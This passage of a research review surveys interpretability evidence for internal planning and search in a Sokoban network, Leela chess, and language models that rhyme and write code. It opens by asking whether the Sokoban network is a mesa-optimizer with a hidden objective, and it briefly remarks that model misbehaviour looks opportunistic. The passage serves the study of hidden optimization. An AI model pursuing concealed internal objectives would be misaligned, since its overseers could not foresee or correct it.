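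Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer. It clearly runs some kind of optimization process, but Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires an explicitly represented objective. Here the objective is spread over the values at targets and walls and the kernels that carry them, so whether the network meets the definition depends on how explicit the objective has to be. Some of the network's choices also remain unexplained, including when it switches from one box to another.

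### Where the plan fades

The network was trained only on boards of 10 × 10 squares. It solves a zigzag level of adjustable size up to 15 × 15 squares but fails on larger versions. On large boards, the values in the path channels fade as the path gets longer, and the plan cannot extend beyond about 10 to 15 squares.

Multiplying the weights that update the hidden states by 1.2 lets the network solve zigzag levels of up to 25 × 25, and another type of level up to 40 × 40. Multiplying them by 1.4 can make the plan circle endlessly while the values elsewhere change chaotically. The network has therefore learned a fairly general way of finding paths, but the strength of its weights suits only the distances in its training levels. A network that fails on larger problems may still have learned to search.

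The search structure appeared early in training, with the mutual suppression between directions in place after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. Four other independently trained networks developed similar channels and kernels.

Looking for such structures is becoming easier to automate, though automated investigators can miss the most interesting findings. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and the question that Bush and colleagues had asked, without the answers or internet access. Du and Chung divided the original paper into 11 findings, and the agents recovered 8.33 of them on average. The agents were better at reading future moves with probes than at changing the network's plans or explaining how it builds them, and they did not discover that it plans from both ends. An investigation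 that finds only that future moves can be read from a network may therefore have overlooked a search.

### Look-ahead in Leela

In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in a 15-layer version of Leela's move-choosing chess network. There is good evidence that the network uses future moves and weaker evidence that it compares alternatives. They selected 23,601 puzzle positions that the network solved but simple heuristics were unlikely to solve, so their results apply to positions where look-ahead was especially likely, rather than to chess in general.

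They tested the network in three ways. First, they used causal patching, as Curth and colleagues did with family stories, and copied the hidden state of one square from a slightly altered position into the original. Patching the square where the third move of the correct line would land (the player's second move, after the opponent's reply) had an unusually large effect on the network's first move. Second, they found an attention head, a component that moves information between squares, that carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first's. Third, they trained probes to read the third move from the hidden states. Cruz later found more heads of this kind and extended the analysis to seven moves ahead.

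Sandmann and colleagues repeated these tests on 8,648 *forgotten puzzles*, in which an intermediate layer has the right move but the final output doesn't. They still found look-ahead. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles. The attention head has 4,096 connections between pairs of squares. In 61.6 percent of forgotten puzzles, cutting the single connection from the third move's landing square to the first's had a larger effect than cutting all the others together.

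But the network often does not depend on that connection to find the move. Sandmann and colleagues cut the connection in the forgotten puzzles where patching showed look-ahead and the next-to-last layer still preferred the right move. This changed the preference in 29.9 percent of them. In the others, the network may have used different heads or recognised a familiar pattern.

Most of the correct moves in forgotten puzzles begin a line that sacrifices material, and the network usually plays something quieter instead. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play. When they altered the hidden states to reduce the weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. This shows that the preference matters, but it does not prove that the change let the network play moves it had already found by look-ahead, because bolder play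 suits puzzles in which the right move is so often a sacrifice. On a general set of puzzles, the same change also led the network to solve 34.4 percent of those that no layer had solved before.

Leela can also estimate the chance of winning from a position. In 97.0 percent of forgotten puzzles, its estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it had chosen. Running the network on both resulting positions and comparing the estimates would therefore nearly always have identified the correct move of the two. The forward pass that chooses the move does not reliably make an equivalent comparison, even when it represents the right continuation. Leela's look-ahead causally affects its choice of move, but how much it compares different lines is uncertain.

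### Planned rhymes

Researchers who study language models usually use "planning" in a narrower sense than search, to mean that a model represents a word it will write later and prepares for it. In a well-known example from 2025, Lindsey and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model replied, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found features (patterns of activity that each stand for one concept) for "rabbit" and "habit" in the hidden state at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the planned word affected the words before it as well as the rhyme.

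Haiku thus represented two candidates and used one of them. The experiment does not show that it internally composed two complete lines and evaluated which was better. It could have activated several words that rhyme and fit the topic, then used the most strongly activated one.

Studies of open models disagree about how common such planning is. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) studied 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights and described planning as a universal mechanism. They computed the average difference between hidden states for two rhyme sounds, such as "-ain" and "-ight", and added it at the last word of the first line or at the line break. Adding it at the last word changed the rhyme in every model, but adding it at the line break had a marked effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

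In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) obtained a similar pattern by copying hidden states. For instance, when the first line of a couplet ended in "fright", they inserted a hidden state from a version of the line ending in "fear". The table shows how often the second line rhymed with the inserted word when they replaced the state in every layer.

| Model | State copied at the last word | State copied at the line break |
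|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Replacing the model's state at the last word of the first line is much like replacing the word itself, so a changed rhyme shows only that the model uses the word it has to rhyme with. The line break is a better place to look for a plan, because a model that uses information stored there has prepared the rhyme before starting the second line. Of the 14 models that Ma and Rui tested, only Gemma 3 27B clearly did this. Probes could also read the rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models, but those models didn't use the information there. Each of the study's percentages comes from only five pairs of prompts.

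In Gemma 3 27B, five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Replacing only what they carry produced the new rhyme 57 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for replacing the whole hidden state at the best single layer. Copying a rhyme sound forward takes little computation and doesn't require the model to compare plans.

Researchers also dispute whether the words before the rhyme prepare for it. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had each model complete what remained. Every model produced a word with the original rhyme sound more often than chance. Lines written under steering passed the test about as often as ordinary ones, so a shared topic probably doesn't fully explain the result.

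Hanna and Ameisen used a stricter comparison on Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion weights. They pushed the models towards a new rhyme and found that the resulting line led to that rhyme no more easily than the original line did. The models represented the required sound but hardly adapted the rest of the line to it.

The same models did plan over shorter distances. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a". Qwen3 14B correctly chose "an" more than 80 percent of the time, but did so less often when Hanna and Ameisen suppressed its features for the coming noun. Strengthening those features in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models corrected many of their mistakes. This is planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition, since a future word causes an earlier one, but it requires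 only one candidate word and one rule of grammar.

### How often a model plans when it writes code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned these ideas into a test that works at any distance. Suppose the model is about to write token yₙ and will later write yₘ. A feature counts as part of a plan for yₘ if it meets two criteria:

- *Future-token encoding:* yₘ is among the tokens whose probability the feature raises most.
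- *Precursor influence:* subtracting the feature at an earlier position changes yₙ, changes at least one token between yₙ and yₘ, and removes yₘ from the output.

If the feature affects yₘ only just before the model writes it, they call this improvisation. They leave a case undecided if yₘ already appears in the prompt or if the intervention turns the output into nonsense.

Given the couplet about the carrot, Gemma 2 2B produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met both criteria, so the model appears to have found the rhyme at the last moment. A rhyming line alone is therefore not evidence of planning.

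Nainani and colleagues also examined 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of the model had solved. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, while the other 36 fitted neither label. In one task, the model had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which Python numbers as 1. It wrote a comma after the list's name because it was going to specify that item. When they suppressed the feature for "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

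The base model, which was not instruction-tuned, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only seven of the 13 planning tasks. In one failure, it had features for two competing continuations of a formula, one correct and one wrong. When the features for the wrong continuation were suppressed, the model produced the correct formula. Of the findings in these language-model studies, this is the closest to a choice between alternatives, but there is no evidence that the model worked out the consequences of either continuation before choosing.

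The test is also limited as a detector of search because it measures whether one future word has an early effect. A model that recalls a stored phrase as a unit could pass without searching. A model that searches and settles on an action before writing anything could fail, because there would be no future word for the test to find.

### Many small heuristics

Some tasks that seem to need an algorithm don't require one. Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that language models can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of a general procedure. Suppose one heuristic favours answers between 150 and 160 and another favours answers ending in 4. Together they pick out 154 without carrying a digit. With enough such rules, a model could get most sums right without having a short program for addition.

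*LLMs as Giant Lookup Tables of Shallow Circuits*, an essay from March 2026, extends this picture to language models in general. It suggests that a model contains a vast number of small, shallow circuits that share the same neurons and can build on one another's output, and that another shallow computation selects which circuits to use. This would explain how models can be capable without the internal structure that *Agent structure problem* describes. In support, the essay observes that models often try one strategy after another without learning much from the last failure, and that their misbehaviour tends to look opportunistic rather than part of a larger plan.

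Several replies accept the description but reject the conclusions drawn from it. One points out that people also rely mostly on shallow heuristics and still reason. The essay treats the token passed from one forward pass to the next as a bottleneck of about ten bits. Commenters answer that later passes can also read the hidden states of earlier tokens, which hold far more information. Another reply notes that a model can build almost any program by combining enough shallow circuits.

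The Sokoban network is evidence that a limit on depth doesn't separate heuristics from search. It has only nine layers of computation per move, but it keeps unfinished plans for the next step, so it still builds routes, prunes them and chooses between them. The essay's account of language models is plausible and fits the improvised rhymes and the heuristics for arithmetic. But its evidence comes mainly from observing behaviour, which cannot establish what the models compute internally.

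### The known cases and the proxies

Few researchers have applied the proxies for hidden computation to the networks whose mechanisms we understand best. The table pairs each proxy with each network, and a dash marks a combination that none of the studies discussed so far reports.

| Proxy | Sokoban network | Leela | Language models tested for planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer use or late-settling answers | – | Run: playing strength and puzzle solving by layer | Run on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, but not on rhymes |
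| Hidden-state prediction | – | – | Run on a 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2, but not on rhymes |
| Effective Logical Depth | No written steps to delete | No written steps to delete | Run on Llama 3.1 8B, for sums and school mathematics |
| Extra iterations | Run: solve rate rises by 4.7% | Fixed number of layers | Fixed number of layers per token |
| Copy with shared blocks | Sharing already built in | – | – |
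| Imitation by a cheaper network | – | – | – |

The Sokoban network searches, and extra iterations improve its performance, which is some evidence that this measurement can detect search. The extra iterations help because the network's paths grow by a limited number of squares in each pass. But nobody has reported the same measurement on a Sokoban network known to rely on heuristics, so we can't tell how well it distinguishes search from heuristics.

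The shared-block test is less informative than it looks for the Sokoban network, because its designers built it to reuse its layers regardless of what it learned. The network's size is also a poor guide to the length of its search procedure. The output stage only turns the finished plan into a move, but it has about 800,000 weights, more than half of the network's total. A replacement with 135 weights chose the same move 77.9 percent of the time. An estimate of the network's description length would therefore mostly measure a part that does no planning.

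Sandmann and colleagues let Leela's intermediate layers choose moves and rated the resulting play. The rating was 351 before the first layer, 1,117 after the twelfth and 2,268 after the fifteenth, so the last three layers account for 60 percent of the gain. This may not mean that the network does most of its computation late. The ranking of moves bears almost no relation to the final one until the last few layers, and in forgotten puzzles the final layer replaces a right answer with a safer, wrong one. A measure of late-settling answers would count that replacement as extra thinking, although a learned preference seems to cause it.

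Researchers have applied the proxies and the direct tests to some of the same language models, but never on the same task. Csordás and colleagues found that the later layers of Llama 3.1 70B depend little on one another when it does mathematics. Ma and Rui found that the same model does not use a plan at the line break when it rhymes. These results are compatible, but neither could be predicted from the other, and a model can plan in one task and improvise in another, as Gemma 2 2B does with code.

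The Sokoban network offers the best opportunity for a fair test because researchers saved copies of it throughout training. They could run each proxy on copies from before and after routes began to suppress each other, using levels that both copies solve. This would keep the architecture and task the same, and the main remaining difficulty would be that other abilities also improved in between. As a second control, they could take the finished network and remove only the connections that make routes compete. If a proxy gave the same score with and without those connections, it would not be responding to the choice between plans.
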